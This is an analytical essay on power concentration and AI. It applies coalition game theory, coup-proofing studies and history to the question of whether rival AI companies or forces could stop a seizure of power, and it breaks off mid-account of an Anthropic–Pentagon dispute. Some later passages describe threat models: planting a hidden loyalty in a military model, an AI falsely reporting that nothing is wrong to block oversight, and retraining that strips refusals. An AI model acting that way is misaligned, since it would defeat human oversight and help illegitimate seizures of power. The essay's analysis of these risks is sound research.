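Suppose a leading company has a 60% chance of seizing power, and each of its three rivals would then lose everything it owns, worth 100. Resisting costs a rival 20 in lost contracts and legal fees and lowers the leader's chance by ten percentage points. If all three resist, each pays 20 and its expected loss from a seizure falls by 30. But a rival's own resistance saves it only 10, so it does better by letting the other two pay, which economists call free riding. Since all three reason this way, none of them resists.

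Free riding matters less when resistance needs every rival. Suppose one or two rivals resisting would achieve nothing, while all three together would bring the leader's chance down to 30%. A rival that trusts the other two saves 30 by spending 20, so it joins them. If it doubts either one, it stays out, because it would probably be spending 20 for nothing.

Both situations could arise with AI. If one company wins a lawsuit against an illegal seizure order, the ruling protects its competitors too, so they can let that company pay the legal bills. Cutting off an army's access to AI works only if every supplier takes part.

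### Why two partners fall out and three may not

Siding with the strongest would be safer if somebody could hold the strongest to its promises. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, worked out what happens when nobody can. (A journal published the final version in 2008.)

In their model, each player has a fixed amount of power, and the powers of allies add up. A group with more than half of the total can expel everyone else without any loss to itself. Its members divide the spoils in proportion to their power, and those expelled get nothing. But members who hold more than half of the winning group's power can then expel the rest, whatever they promised. The players know all this and anticipate later expulsions.

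If two players have powers of 4 and 5, the stronger one has more than half of the total, so it expels the weaker one and rules alone. The same happens with any two players unless their powers are equal.

If a third player with a power of 3 joins them, the total is 12. No player has a majority alone, but any two could expel the third. The players with 3 and 4, for example, have 7 between them and could expel the player with 5. The player with 4 would then expel the player with 3, who foresees this and refuses to take part. The weaker member of every other pair refuses for the same reason, so all three stay in power. They form a self-enforcing coalition, which is a ruling group in which no smaller group is both willing and able to expel the rest.

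A trio breaks up if one member has more power than the other two combined, as with powers of 3, 4 and 8. A larger group lasts unless some smaller group inside it holds more than half of its power and would itself last. If several smaller groups qualify, the one with the least total power forms, because its members get the biggest shares.

| Powers at the start | Who ends up in power | Reason |
|---|---|---|
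| 4, 5 | 5 | The 5 has a majority |
| 3, 4, 5 | All three | Every pair would break up |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4, 5 | They have 12 of 22, and the 10 would dominate any two partners |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 4, 7, 10 | They can hold together without the 2 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10, 20 | All five | Every smaller majority would break up |
| 4, 5, 10, 20 | 20 | The other three have only 19 |

When four players have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weaker players unite against the strongest. The strongest would like to recruit two of them, but it has more power than any two combined, so anyone who joined it would be eliminated next. The three weaker players together have a narrow majority, 12 to 10, and can trust one another afterwards. None of them can free ride, because without even the weakest, the other two would have only 9 against 10.

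The outcome is different with powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10. The three weakest players have 13 of the 23 units and could expel the 10. But the 7 would then outweigh the 2 and the 4 combined, so those two refuse to help it. Instead, the 4, 7 and 10 form a stable trio and expel the 2. Players may therefore unite against the weakest rather than the strongest.

### How one small loss can end a balance

When five players have powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, the strongest has just under half of the total. The other four have a combined power of 22 and could expel it, but the three weakest would then turn on the player with 10, as they do in the four-player case. That player therefore wants the strongest to stay. The strongest can't find partners for an attack of its own, because once any one player had gone, it would outweigh the remaining three combined, so all five players remain.

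Suppose the strongest player has 20 units of power and its four rivals have 10, 5, 4 and 3. Together the rivals have 22, which is enough to stop the strongest player. If the weakest rival drops out, the others have only 19 and the strongest player rules alone, even though the weakest had just 7% of the total power. Losing any other rival has the same effect.

A would-be sole ruler in the position of the 20 could therefore gain more from absorbing a minor rival, such as an AI company running out of money, than from fighting a major one. A competition authority that judged the purchase by size would have little reason to object, and the larger companies might welcome the loss of a competitor. If the buyer also kept the acquired company's chips and staff, it would have 23 against 19.

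Adding a rival can be destabilising too. When powers are nearly equal, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on can last, each size being one more than double the last. Three players are stable for the reason already given. In a group of four, five or six, at least one set of three has a majority and can safely expel the others. Among seven, no three have a majority, and any group of four, five or six would break up, so all seven stay. On this logic, a fourth laboratory as strong as each of the present three would add another check on the leader, but it would also give three of the four a reason to remove the other.

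### The fall of Beria

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the five-player case with the Politburo, the committee that ran the Soviet Union, with Stalin as the player with a power of 20. They point to several deaths that changed the balance of power, beginning with the suicides of Mikhail Tomsky in 1936 and Sergo Ordzhonikidze in 1937. Over the next two years Stalin had many current and former members shot, including some who had helped condemn their colleagues. Several quieter years followed, until Andrei Zhdanov died in 1948 and his rivals had his allies executed. When Stalin turned on Vyacheslav Molotov and Anastas Mikoyan in late 1952, their colleagues resisted, and both men outlived him.

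After Stalin died in March 1953, Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled the police and the secret police, became perhaps the most powerful man in the country. In the model, he is the 10 facing the 3, the 4 and the 5. His colleagues arrested him in June and had him shot in December.

Beria's fall fits the model well, but the other evidence is weaker. Nobody measured these men's power, and the numbers fit the story partly because the economists chose them to illustrate it. Tomsky had lost his seat on the Politburo in 1930, so his death could hardly have upset a balance among its members. The group that removed Beria didn't last. In 1957 Molotov, Georgy Malenkov and Lazar Kaganovich won over most of the inner circle against Nikita Khrushchev, but they lost because he could appeal to the much larger Central Committee outside it.

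Beria's opponents also relied on surprise. Malenkov had been Beria's ally, and army officers seized Beria at a meeting before his forces knew anything was wrong. The arrest worked because those forces took their orders through him. A future ruler might tell AI systems in advance what to do if he disappeared, and then arresting him wouldn't be enough.

### Adapting the model to AI

In the model, a majority always wins, however narrow it is. Skaperdas uses a contest formula that allows for luck, which can remove the weaker players' reason to attack. If m is 1, so that each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, the 3, 4 and 5 have a 55% chance of beating the 10. The 3 starts with 3 of the 22 units of power, or 13.6%. Victory would raise its share to 25%, but a 55% chance of 25% is worth the same 13.6% it already had. This holds for every player and every possible coalition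 when m is 1, so any damage from the fight would make attacking a mistake.

If m is 4, the trio's chance rises to 67% and the 3's expected share rises to about 17%, so the 3 can accept a modest amount of damage. Rivals therefore have more reason to attack a leader where m is high, as it may be in cyberwarfare.

The players also make proposals and vote on them, so nobody can strike while the others are still talking. A real leader might not wait. If the player with strength 10 could disable the player with strength 5 first, it would face only the other two, whose combined strength is 7. A leader could also outgrow its rivals. If its strength doubled every three months and theirs every six, it would overtake the trio's combined strength, which starts at 12, in about seven weeks.

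Rivals also don't know one another's strength as precisely as the model requires. If compute were the only source of power, and only the five laboratories in Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 mattered, the model's outcome would change several times within Epoch AI's wide range for Google DeepMind's compute. At 1.55 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind rules with Meta and SpaceXAI. At 1.65 million, Anthropic takes Meta's place. At 2.4 million, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI expel Google DeepMind. These results aren't forecasts, but they suggest how hard it would be for a company to work out whom it could trust, and a company that couldn't tell might well wait.

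The fight can also change the rivals' relative strength. *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* (Jandoc, 2016) finds that coalitions can stop being self-enforcing when players' power grows with their winnings. If the 3, 4 and 5 expel the 10 and share its data centres in proportion to their power, they remain as evenly matched as before. But if the 5 ends up with more than six of the ten units, it outweighs the other two combined and can rule alone. The 3 and the 4 would need to settle who gets the data centres before they attacked, and they couldn't enforce the settlement afterwards.

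Finally, the powers of an army and a frontier AI company don't simply add up, because together they can do things that neither could do alone. This may keep them allied even when one is much stronger, since the stronger partner would lose what the weaker one provides by expelling it. The company loses this protection once the army can run the model itself, so a company that sides with a commander is safer if it keeps the model on its own machines.

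### When it pays to be weaker

The economist Gordon Tullock conjectured that juntas, groups that rule together after seizing power, tend to give way to one-man rule. The three economists who developed the coalition model later agreed that this happens if the members are shortsighted. Farsighted members stop expelling one another once the remaining group is self-enforcing. The ruling group also tends to be larger than in a democracy, where institutions enforce agreements, so a bare majority can share power without fearing a further split.

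A player may therefore gain by giving up power. When four players have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the strongest ends up with nothing. If it first cut its power to 4.5, it and the players with 3 and 4 would be the stable majority with the least combined power. It would replace the player with 5 in the ruling group and get 39% of the spoils.

The leading AI company could try something similar by handing data centres to an independent body or selling its best model to competitors. But competitors would have to believe it had kept nothing back, so giving up chips would be more convincing than sharing a model.

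Real dictatorships offer some support for both Tullock and his critics. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, cite an estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. People close to a ruler evidently can work together against him, although the count leaves out plots that never started. They also report that many dictatorships are usually in a balance between factions that can't defeat one another. But they assume that no dictator rules alone. Advanced AI might change that, and a ruler who no longer needed the factions would have less reason to tolerate them.

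### What people do in the laboratory

Jandoc also tested a simple version of the model with students at the University of Hawaii. They played in groups of three, with powers of 20, 35 and 45, for a pot of money that was usually $5. In theory all three should share the pot, since the stronger member of any pair could expel the other and keep everything.

In the first few games, at least half of the groups ended with one player taking the whole pot. Players with a power of 35 usually proposed a pair with the player who had 20, and about half of the players with 20 accepted offers to form a pair. Some players with 20 proposed pairing with the player who had 35. When the vote on such a proposal passed, the player with 35 went on to take the whole pot 79% of the time.

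The students learned from experience. All three shared the pot in about 30% of the early games, 40% of the later ones and half of the very last ones. More money may also have helped. Sharing was more common when the pot rose to $50, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two tests. Companies and generals facing a real coup wouldn't get a dozen practice games. They would have lawyers, advisers and probably AI systems to explain the trap to them, but the offers they had to assess would be much more complicated than three numbers on a screen.

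In *Too Big to Prevail*, Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021) tested more directly whether people avoid a strong partner. They put 240 participants at Wuhan University into groups of four. Three members of each group had 4 votes each, and the fourth had either 7 or 9. Any coalition with more than half of the votes won a prize. In some sessions, members made a binding agreement on how to divide the prize when they formed the coalition. In others, they divided it afterwards, and anyone with more than two thirds of the coalition's votes could dictate the split.

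A player with 9 votes whose only partner has 4 holds 69% of the pair's votes, enough to take the entire prize without the partner's consent. A player with 7 votes holds only 64% and still needs that consent. This difference had a large effect.

| How often the strong player was in the winning coalition | 7 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Binding division | 86% | 95% |
| Division afterwards | 93% | 49% |

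The weaker players willingly joined a player with 7 votes, and they joined one with 9 if the agreement was binding, so strength alone didn't deter them. When agreements weren't binding, the three weaker players united without the player with 9 votes in about half of the successful coalitions, and that player's average share of the prize fell from 64% to 32%.

Even so, the strongest player got into the winning coalition almost half of the time. Joining it wasn't always foolish, because many strong players chose not to take everything. Their weak partners received 26% of the prize on average, not far below the 33% that each weak player got when the three united. A would-be sole ruler might be less generous than a student dividing a small sum.

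In a third set of sessions, players could send messages before choosing a coalition. The strong players with 9 votes promised attractive terms, but more than half of those who proposed a division in their messages later asked for more than they had proposed. On average they asked for 49% in their messages and 70% later. The promises did not improve their chance of being in the winning coalition.

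Reliable courts protect a weak company from an unlawful seizure, which makes it harder to remove anyone. But the results suggest that if courts would also enforce a leader's promise of money or shares, the leader could recruit allies much more easily. A head of state who ignored the constitution but left commercial law intact might find many companies willing to accept such a deal.

### Promises with something behind them

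A company that sides with the strongest rival needs to know whether it will receive power or only money. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2022) distinguishes the two. A deal counts as sharing power only if breaking it would hurt the ruler. Saudi Arabia gives its citizens money without sharing power in this sense. They get well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics, but the jobs don't help them challenge the government if it breaks the bargain.

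Strong institutions can impose that cost. For example, a ruler who has given a legislature real control over spending has to fight to get it back. Weak institutions create what Meng and colleagues call a Catch-22. A promise to share power through them is no more believable than any other promise, so the ruler's partners need some force of their own, as when rebels keep their weapons after a civil war. Those weapons make the promise more credible, but they also make it easier to overthrow the ruler, who may therefore refuse the deal.

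Suppose a would-be sole ruler offers the head of a smaller AI company a billion dollars in shares and a seat on the board of a national project. The company can punish a broken promise only if it keeps its chips and weights, but a deal that lets it keep them is less useful to the ruler, who wanted to be rid of a rival. The companies that merge in *AI 2027* give up most of their compute, so their leaders' influence depends on the rules of the joint committee and on the AI continuing to obey them.

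The strongest holder might still prefer to buy a rival's help for just long enough to defeat the others. A company facing bankruptcy within a year could reasonably accept, even if it expected to be betrayed in five.

### How often states have united

States have faced the same three choices for thousands of years, and scholars disagree about which one states usually pick. The political scientist Christopher Layne describes a "seemingly ironclad rule" that, since about 1500, states seeking dominance have provoked the other great powers to unite and defeat them. Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler all fit this pattern.

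Nearly all of that evidence comes from modern Europe and the global system that grew out of it. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight studies of other times and places, including ancient India, the rise of Rome, pre-Columbian America and early modern East Asia, and concludes that much of the conventional wisdom about the balance of power fails outside Europe. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), a journal article presenting the same research, found no general tendency for states to restore a balance.

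Assyria's neighbors made all three choices. In 853 BCE about a dozen kings, led by Damascus, fought the Assyrian army at Qarqar in Syria and held it off. The alliance survived several more campaigns. Then a usurper took the throne in Damascus and the alliance collapsed. When the Assyrians returned in 841, Damascus faced them without its old allies, and the king of Israel paid them tribute. During the next century, Assyria conquered most of the region.

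China's Warring States had several centuries of experience with alliances, but still failed to stop Qin, the strongest of them. Qin used bribes and threats to break up the coalitions against it, while its rivals kept fighting one another for territory. It conquered them one by one, gaining land and soldiers for the next war with each victory, and defeated the last in 221 BCE.

Wohlforth and colleagues emphasize this last point. A conqueror becomes much more dangerous if it can govern what it takes and use it for further conquests. This was difficult in modern Europe, partly because conquered populations rebelled. A data centre has no population to rebel. If its new owner can run it without the old staff, absorbing it might strengthen a leading AI company or a head of state the way absorbing other states strengthened Qin.

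Uniting late may be useless. According to Stuenkel's (2015) review of a book by Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth on American dominance, they argue that once power is concentrated enough, other states can largely no longer constrain the leader. No great-power alliance formed against the United States in the years after the Soviet collapse. One reason may be that the other great powers couldn't have matched it. Another is that France and Japan had little reason to fear that America would take them over.

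Rivals of someone trying to seize sole power within a country would have far more reason to be afraid than countries facing a superpower, and would find it harder to stay neutral. A medium-sized country can use its own borders and army to stay out of a superpower's quarrels, but a neutral AI company still needs electricity, chips and permits from the country that the strongest holder is trying to control.

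## What happened when states kept rival armed forces

An army that can defend a country can also overthrow its government, so rulers have often created rival forces that could fight back, such as a presidential guard, a militarized police force or a militia. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin, who has studied it, told Hamilton College in 2020 that the extra forces must report to the government separately from the military chain of command and have access to the centres of power that plotters attack.

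These rivalries existed inside single countries, and many were tested by a real attempt to seize power. They are therefore better evidence about domestic rivals than alliances between states are, although the rivals had soldiers rather than AI.

### Why coups fail more often

Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed. In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), De Bruin found that they succeed less often against rulers who counterbalance, meaning those who keep rival armed forces. She developed the argument in a 2020 book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*. She recorded the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, using more than 2,200 memoirs, government documents, news reports and other sources. Her data included rulers who fell, whereas many earlier studies, as she explains in *6+1 Questions* (2021), looked only at rulers who had counterbalanced and stayed in power, which made it hard to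 tell whether the rival forces had saved them.

More counterbalancing is estimated to make coups much less likely to succeed, but the size of the effect depends on how counterbalancing is measured. Estimates for up to 151 countries between 1962 and 2008 compare countries with little counterbalancing (the 20th percentile) to countries with a lot (the 80th). If counterbalancing is measured by the number of separate forces able to fight on the ground, a coup's chance of success falls from 77% to 22%. If the measure combines the number of rival forces with their size, the chance falls from 69% to 36%. If it counts only the size of the paramilitary forces, the chance falls by about a third.

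Rival forces could stop a coup in two ways. They might prevent plotters from organizing, because the commanders of separate forces rarely meet and can't easily find out who would join a plot. They might also fight the plotters. Members of a presidential guard have good reason to do so, since a new ruler would probably disband a force that the old ruler could use to return to power. The plotters can promise to keep the guard, but nobody can enforce that promise after the coup.

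De Bruin looked for both mechanisms in sixteen coup attempts, twelve failed and four successful. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, she found that the threat of resistance mattered much more than the difficulty of organizing. Sixteen cases are too few to show how often each mechanism operates, but studying closely who acted and why gives better evidence about motives than counting security forces.

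One of her cases is Kenya. On August 1, 1982, junior members of the air force seized air bases and the national radio station, and announced they had overthrown President Daniel arap Moi. Moi had a paramilitary police force, the General Service Unit, about a quarter the size of the army. The unit and loyal army troops attacked the rebels and soon defeated them. Holding the radio station hadn't convinced the other forces that the government was finished. The army did much of the fighting, so the General Service Unit wasn't solely responsible for the defeat, but the airmen controlled only one force and had to defeat several others.

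A rival force may be able to stop a coup without defeating the plotters, by keeping them from capturing the leader. *If You’ll Be My Bodyguard*, which uses data on leaders during coups from 1950 to 2017, finds that coups are more likely to succeed when plotters capture the leader, and suggests that a presidential guard makes capture less likely. A leader who stays free for a few hours can tell undecided commanders that the outcome is still open.

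### Whether rival forces deter attempts

De Bruin found that counterbalancing makes coups fail more often, but she didn't find that it reduces the number of attempts. Creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. Soldiers may resent a new organisation that gets money and status they regard as their own, and want to strike before it is ready.

The kind of force seems to matter. New militias and intelligence services were followed by more coup attempts, while new presidential guards and militarized police forces had no statistically significant effect. De Bruin also compared four countries. Rulers in Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and survived. Ghana's ruler created a presidential guard and fell to a coup in 1966, and Mali's created a militia and fell to one in 1968. Ghana fits poorly with the larger sample, in which presidential guards didn't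 significantly raise the risk of an attempt.

Jonathan Powell reached a different conclusion about attempts in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012). Using a global sample from 1961 to 2000, he found that counterbalancing deters coup attempts, as does generous spending on the army, which makes soldiers less willing to rebel. However, Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, cite a study that found no evidence of an effect on either attempts or outcomes. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that sophisticated measures against coups keep rulers in office longer, but that the risk of a coup stays high throughout that time.

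Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État*, tested how much such results depend on the researcher's choices. A study of coups must control for other causes, such as economic growth or earlier coups, and researchers disagree about which to include. Gassebner and colleagues therefore ran more than three million regressions with different combinations of 66 possible causes, using monthly data from 164 countries between 1952 and 2011. They called a cause robust if at least 90% of its estimated effects lay on the same side of zero. Slow economic growth and earlier coups were robust, but measures for preventing coups were not.

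That result casts doubt on Powell's finding about attempts and fits De Bruin's. It doesn't bear on her main finding, because Gassebner and colleagues didn't study whether the attempts succeeded. They also warn that a cause may have an effect even if it fails such a strict test. In a review of De Bruin's book, Gutmann writes that this work left him "unimpressed" with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He wanted to see how her results on coup success would change with other measures of counterbalancing.

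| Work | Fewer attempts? | Fewer successes? |
|---|---|---|
| De Bruin | No, and more in the year after a new force appears | Yes |
| *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* | Yes | Yes |
| Gassebner and colleagues | No robust effect | Not tested |
| Study cited by Böhmelt and Pilster | No evidence | No evidence |

Some of the confusion comes from the word "coup", which can mean an attempt or a success. Powell (2017) lists De Bruin's article among the studies showing that such measures reduce the likelihood of coups. De Bruin found that they reduce the likelihood of successful coups, but she found no reduction in attempts.

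### How the same history can give different answers

Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster found in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects* that countries with a history of coups copy the counterbalancing of others with a similar history. The rulers most likely to face a coup attempt are therefore also the most likely to have a second force, which can hide a real deterrent effect.

Suppose that without rival forces, 100 countries would each have a 10% chance of a coup attempt every year and another 100 would each have a 2% chance. Rival forces halve the risk, but 80 of the high-risk countries have them and only 20 of the low-risk ones do. The average annual risk is then 4.2% in countries with rival forces and 3.6% in the rest. A researcher who compared only these averages would wrongly conclude that rival forces make attempts slightly more common.

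De Bruin accepts that she can't rule out this explanation for the rise in coup attempts after a ruler creates a new force. A ruler who hears rumours of a plot may set up a guard in March and face the coup in September, even if the guard did nothing to provoke it. The timing can also make a new force look more effective than it is. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators manage to divide their forces when the army might retaliate. If they do it mainly just after defeating a coup, while their opponents are in prison, the new force may seem to have kept the peace when it was the arrests that did so.

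Coup success rates can mislead because plotters choose when to act. Imagine 100 groups of plotters, half with a 70% chance of winning and half with a 30% chance. If all of them try, 50 succeed. Suppose a rival force lowers every group's chance by 20 percentage points and the weaker groups give up. The remaining 50 groups each have a 50% chance, so 25 succeed. The rival force has halved the number of successful coups, but half of all attempts still succeed.

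Powell tries to correct for this with a selection model that estimates the decision to attempt a coup together with the coup's outcome. The results of such models depend on assumptions about what affects each stage, and similar models have shown no significant effect of rival forces on coup attempts.

Researchers also measure rival forces in different ways. One may count every organisation with ground troops, including marines, while another compares the number of paramilitary soldiers with the size of the army. De Bruin looks for forces outside military command that could reach the capital in time. By her measure, a thousand guards beside the palace might matter more than 20,000 border police. She notes in *Mapping coercive institutions* (2021) that a lack of reliable, comparable data on security forces has held back this research.

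Even perfect data might show that a new guard affects coup attempts differently in different countries. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) divides the causes of coups into the benefits of taking part, the strength of the regime and the quality of potential participants' information. A new guard could strengthen the regime and make it harder to tell who would join a coup, but it could also anger the army enough to make a coup more attractive. Whether attempts rise or fall depends on which effect is larger.

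The evidence that rival forces help defeat coups is therefore stronger than the evidence that they deter attempts. If the same holds for AI, having several rival holders might make a seizure of power less likely to succeed without making attempts rare, and each attempt could do a lot of damage.

### When neither side gives way

Most coups end quickly because soldiers don't want to fight one another and join whichever side seems to be winning. A force that will lose everything under the new government has less reason to give in. In *How Coups Escalate to Civil War*, De Bruin (2016) estimates that about a quarter of civil wars begin when the security forces split after a failed coup. She argues that this is most likely when several independent forces have troops near the centres of power. In her later book, she found that coup attempts don't often lead to civil war, but that keeping rival armed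 forces raises the risk.

In September 1963 the Dominican Republic's armed forces removed Juan Bosch, the elected president, without bloodshed. Elías Wessin y Wessin, who commanded a tank force separate from the regular army, helped lead the coup. In April 1965 other officers rose against the government that had replaced Bosch's, hoping to restore him. They took the presidential palace, but this time Wessin opposed them, with the air force on his side. The rebels handed out weapons to civilians, and thousands of people died in the war that followed. The United States sent more than 20,000 troops. The separate tank force existed both times, but its commander had helped carry out the first coup and had a great deal to lose from the second.

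Counterbalancing can also cause civil wars that don't start with a coup. Powell (2014) argues in *Trading coups for civil war* that rulers who fear their armies keep them weak and give the best troops and weapons to a guard that stays in the capital, so rebels in the provinces face poorly equipped soldiers. In Zaire, Mobutu Sese Seko refused to send his elite paratroopers to fight the rebels who overthrew him.

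Powell tested the argument using data on 49 African countries from 1970 to 2000. He counted a conflict as starting when fighting between the government and an armed group killed at least 25 people in a year.

| Effective ground forces | Estimated chance of a new conflict each year |
|---|---|
| One | 1.1% |
| Two | 1.8% |
| Three | 3.2% |
| Four | 5.9% |

If these risks stayed the same for ten years, a country with one force would have about a 10% chance of at least one new conflict, and a country with four would have a 46% chance. The estimates are imprecise. The extra forces may not have caused the whole difference, because a ruler who expects a rebellion may create more forces.

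### Sudan and Russia

In 2013, the government of Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, organized militias from the war in Darfur into the Rapid Support Forces, under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, partly to protect Bashir from the army. It later placed them under the president's authority. In April 2019, after months of protests, the army and the Rapid Support Forces together removed Bashir. In October 2021, they jointly overthrew the civilian-led government that was supposed to prepare elections.

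The partners then disagreed about how to merge their forces. The army wanted to absorb the Rapid Support Forces within about two years, while Dagalo wanted ten. Fighting broke out in Khartoum on April 15, 2023, and by early 2025 the war had driven more than 12 million people from their homes. The rivalry had not prevented two coups, because both forces gained from them, and it became violent only when one side was about to lose its independence.

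Something similar set off the mutiny by Wagner, a private military company that fought for Russia in Ukraine. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered irregular units to sign contracts with it by July 1, and Wagner's head, Yevgeny Prigozhin, refused. On June 24 his men took over the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column drove towards Moscow, shooting down several aircraft on the way. It stopped about 200 kilometres from the city after Prigozhin accepted a deal to leave for Belarus. He died in a plane crash two months later.

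Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the heads of the military, not President Vladimir Putin, so his mutiny may not count as a coup attempt. It is still a useful test of what rival forces do under pressure. Russia has an army, a domestic security service and a National Guard that answers directly to the president. Some pilots attacked Prigozhin's column, but few troops on the ground tried to stop it, and many commanders seem to have waited to see what would happen. A ruler with several forces has more chances of being defended, but each force can also leave the job to the others.

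Both conflicts suggest that absorbing a rival can be as dangerous as creating one. An AI company that learns it will soon become part of a national project has no army, but before it is absorbed it might publish its model weights, cut off customers or help the government's opponents. A company leader who was already considering seizing power would have a reason to do so before then.

### Whom rival forces protect

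*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how AI could weaken civilian control of the state, warns that past coups can only indicate which features of institutions matter, not confirm how a future coup involving AI agents would go. One of these features is whom the rival forces serve.

Counterbalancing normally protects the ruler who sets it up. Moi had made Kenya a one-party state two months before the attempted coup, and he stayed in power until 2002. A failed coup can strengthen a ruler further. De Bruin's example is Turkey after 2016, where President Erdoğan purged soldiers and officials, arrested opponents and closed media organisations. A president who personally commanded three AI-equipped forces would be safer from his generals but would face no closer scrutiny.

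The historical evidence therefore applies best to a coup by a commander or the head of an AI company against an existing government, which can order its other forces to defend it. The evidence applies much less to a head of state who seizes unlimited power from within. De Bruin points out that her book covers traditional military coups, mainly in countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has. It doesn't cover self-coups, in which a sitting leader illegally takes more power.

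Rival AI companies differ from a presidential guard because the president didn't create them and can't choose their leaders. That makes them more useful against a president, but it also means they have no duty to defend the government. A guard expects to disappear if the ruler falls, while a company might expect to keep its customers under the new ruler, or even gain some. De Bruin's mechanism would work only if the company believed the plotter would later take it over, as a plotter with his own AI laboratory probably would.

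### Automated forces

If rival forces defeat coups mainly because some soldiers decide to fight, replacing those soldiers with machines could remove the protection even if the number of forces stays the same. Suppose a country has an army, a national guard and an armed police force, all with autonomous vehicles and drones. In a coup, each force's machines would follow whoever had the authority to command them, or whatever rule their makers had trained into them. A plotter would need only to control the three command systems, or to plant a single hidden loyalty in the model if all three forces used the same one.

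Automation might also remove one of the restraints on civil war. Soldiers often hesitate to fire on other soldiers, which gives both sides time to negotiate. Two automated forces with opposite orders might start fighting immediately, and so fast that commanders would have little chance to stop them. Rival automated forces could therefore be less likely than rival soldiers to stop a plotter who controlled their commands, and could cause more destruction if he didn't control them.

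The machines would therefore need to refuse some orders, whoever gave them. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a document on Claude's values that the company uses in training. The constitution says Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. One of its few absolute rules forbids Claude to assist any attempt to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy.

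Claude uses its judgement in less extreme cases. Anthropic asks it to consider how someone is gaining power, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the action relies on secrecy. Winning an election or building a better product would normally be fair, while fraud, a coup or ignoring a court's ruling would not.

OpenAI addresses the subject through broader prohibitions in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The late 2025 version rules out using the models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life. Someone trying to seize sole power would probably want help with all of these.

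The two documents describe what the companies intend, and training doesn't always produce the intended behaviour. Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-access models. The company acknowledges that some models for specialized uses don't fully fit it, and armed services are likely to want specialized models. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also train it further, which may remove its refusals. A promise about the public version of a model is therefore weak evidence of how a version used in a drone would behave.

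### Refusing and resisting

Even an AI system that always refused to help someone seize power would do less than the General Service Unit did in Kenya. Refusal works well if the plotter depends on the system that refuses, but not in the case Davidson describes, where a tenth of the military's AI is enough if it is loyal to the plotter, because the rest does nothing.

AI developers have good reasons not to go further. Anthropic currently wants Claude to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization, and to object openly without sabotaging its users' work. In its document, OpenAI similarly tells models not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality. A model that fought or informed on people whenever it suspected a coup would sometimes be wrong, and plotters could deceive it, for example with forged evidence that the legitimate government was attempting the coup.

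In many of these cases, honest judges might disagree about which side to resist. In the Dominican Republic in 1965, the rebels broke the law to restore an elected president, and the government they attacked had come to power through an earlier coup. In Sudan in 2023, both commanders had already overthrown a civilian-led government. A rule against helping anyone seize power illegitimately could justify an AI system in refusing both sides in Sudan, but in the Dominican Republic the system would still have to decide whether the law or the last election mattered more.

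A more modest design would let people decide whether to resist and make it easier for them to act. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* proposes one such design, which it calls asymmetric separation. An army's AI systems would stay connected for everyday work, but simple, independent components would hold the narrow powers to verify what the systems were doing, revoke their authority and restore them afterwards. For example, a drone fleet might need a new authorization every day from an office outside the army. If a general used the fleet against the legislature, the office could ground the drones by withholding the next authorization.

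This has some of the advantages of a rival force without a second army that could start a civil war. But a coup that takes six hours could still be over before a daily authorization expires. A very short interval would protect better against a coup but would let an enemy ground the fleet by jamming its communications.

The design also needs information that the plotter can't control. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites research on Ghana in which officers facing a coup acted on their expectations about who would win. In Turkey in 2016, the government kept enough channels of communication to dispute the plotters' claim that they had already won. If the officials who could revoke the drones' authority relied on the army's own AI to know what was happening, a plotter might keep them from doing so by having the AI report that nothing was wrong.

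## Whether AI companies can resist their own government

An AI company that refuses to help a head of state has to survive the government's response. The closest thing to a test of this is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic, one of the three leading AI companies, refused a demand from its own government and sued after the government punished it.

### How the dispute began

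American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. The fullest account of what happened is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Lin found that the military had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and hadn't treated the two limits as a security risk.

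In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its new internal platform and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law hadn't foreseen what AI could do. He debated this with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, by email for three months, and repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

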